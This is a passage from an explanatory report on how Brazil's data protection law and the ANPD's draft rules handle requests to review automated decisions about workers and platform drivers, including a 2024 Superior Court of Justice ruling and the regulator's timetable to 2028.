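Someone who only wanted an explanation would get an answer within 15 days. The answer would have to cover how the system works, the data and criteria it used, the risks, and the steps in the decision. An employer could not refuse a request just by invoking trade secrets in general terms.

The five days would help the accountant if the software had misread her registration. She could point out the mistake before the company ran the software again. The five days would help her less if the software had ignored her experience, because all the data about her would be correct. A reply on the thirtieth day might also come after the company had filled the post.

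The draft is narrower than the law in one respect, because it covers only decisions that *significantly* affect someone's interests or rights, and Article 20 has no such threshold. A rejection would probably meet that threshold, but a small drop in a courier's rating might not.

An employer could refuse to review a decision if it proved "substantial human intervention", presumably in the original decision. Requiring the employer to prove this helps applicants, who can rarely see what happened inside the company. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could not back up its description of its reviewers' work. But the rule, like its European counterparts, gives employers a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do.

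Much would depend on what counts as substantial. If a manager only had to open each file briefly and then follow the score, applicants could lose their right to review without anyone having properly examined their case. To prevent this, the ANPD could require evidence of what the manager examined in each case, which would fit the view in the submissions that mere endorsement is not enough.

The government's lawyers found no obvious illegality in the draft and recommended several changes, but their analysis did not discuss what counts as substantial intervention or whether the reviewer must be human. Their description of the draft also includes no requirement that a person carry out the review.

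They criticized only one part of the review rules, the ban on leaving people in a "worse situation", which they called vague and wanted clarified with objective criteria and practical examples. A review could leave even a rejected applicant worse off. If the employer keeps scores for future vacancies, lowering hers from 52 to 40 could also keep her from getting the next job. A platform reviewing a driver's temporary suspension might find other complaints that could lead to a permanent ban, and it is unclear from the phrase alone whether the platform could act on them.

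### A removed driver before the Superior Court of Justice

The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law, considered the right to review in June 2024. The case, REsp 2.135.783/DF, concerned a driver whom a ride-hailing platform had removed. The court treated the information behind the removal as personal data, so the LGPD applied. It held that a platform must tell a driver why it has suspended his profile, and that he may ask for a review and defend himself.

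The court also held that a platform may suspend a driver immediately if his conduct is serious enough to put the platform or its users at risk, and hear his defence later. It rejected this driver's appeal. The ruling thus accepts review after the event in serious cases, even though the driver can't earn money on the platform in the meantime. (In the Netherlands, by contrast, temporary blocks without human involvement were part of what led to Uber's 2026 fine.)

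The ruling gives some support to the view that due process determines what a review must include. A right of defence would be worthless if the platform could ignore what the driver said, so rerunning the same software on the same records should not be enough. But a right to be heard is not quite a right to a human reviewer, because a platform might argue that its software had considered the driver's written statement. Current language models make that argument less far-fetched than it would have been when Congress debated the veto.

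### The timetable to 2028

A law of February 2026 made the regulator a full regulatory agency and changed its name from National Data Protection Authority to National Data Protection Agency, keeping the initials ANPD. Its draft work programme for the next two years, the *Agenda Regulatória*, divides the subject between two projects.

The draft agenda schedules final approval of the regulation on data subjects' rights, which still covers Article 20 among other provisions, for the first half of 2027. A second item deals specifically with the review of automated decisions. Its topics include procedural rules to protect due process, the information that controllers must provide, and criteria for a possible requirement of human intervention. The ANPD plans to publish an impact analysis in the first half of 2028 and consult the public in the second half.

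The agenda does not include final approval of the second project, so specific rules on human intervention are unlikely before 2029, a decade after the veto. The regulation on data subjects' rights could bring deadlines and a ban on worse outcomes sooner, if the ANPD keeps those parts of the 2025 draft. Employers might then have a deadline for answering review requests before they know whether a person must handle them.

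In a staff note explaining the agenda, ANPD (2026) gives the evaluation of workers by HR algorithms as an example of automated decisions that interfere with people's rights. It adds that people rarely have the technical knowledge to understand or contest such decisions, and that even developers may not know why a model produced a particular result. The agenda itself cites court rulings on transport apps as a reason to act.

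If the ANPD requires a human reviewer, companies may challenge its power to do so. The vetoed paragraph would have required the ANPD to regulate human review. Without it, opponents can argue that a regulator may not impose by regulation a duty that failed to become law. One of the submissions from 2024–2025 already warned that discussing human oversight could create expectations with no basis in the LGPD. The ANPD could reply that it has a general power to regulate data protection and would only be specifying what an effective review involves. This reply would be stronger for a rule limited to certain decisions, such as those about jobs, than for one covering every automated decision, which was the objection in the veto.

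Congress could remove the doubt by legislating. In December 2024, the Senate passed a general bill on artificial intelligence, Bill 2338/2023, which includes a right to human review for people affected by high-risk systems. Some respondents to the ANPD's questions thought the regulator should wait for this bill instead of adding its own obligations. But in its June 2026 suggestions for the agenda, the ANPD's advisory council was still asking for the LGPD to be coordinated with a "future" law on artificial intelligence.
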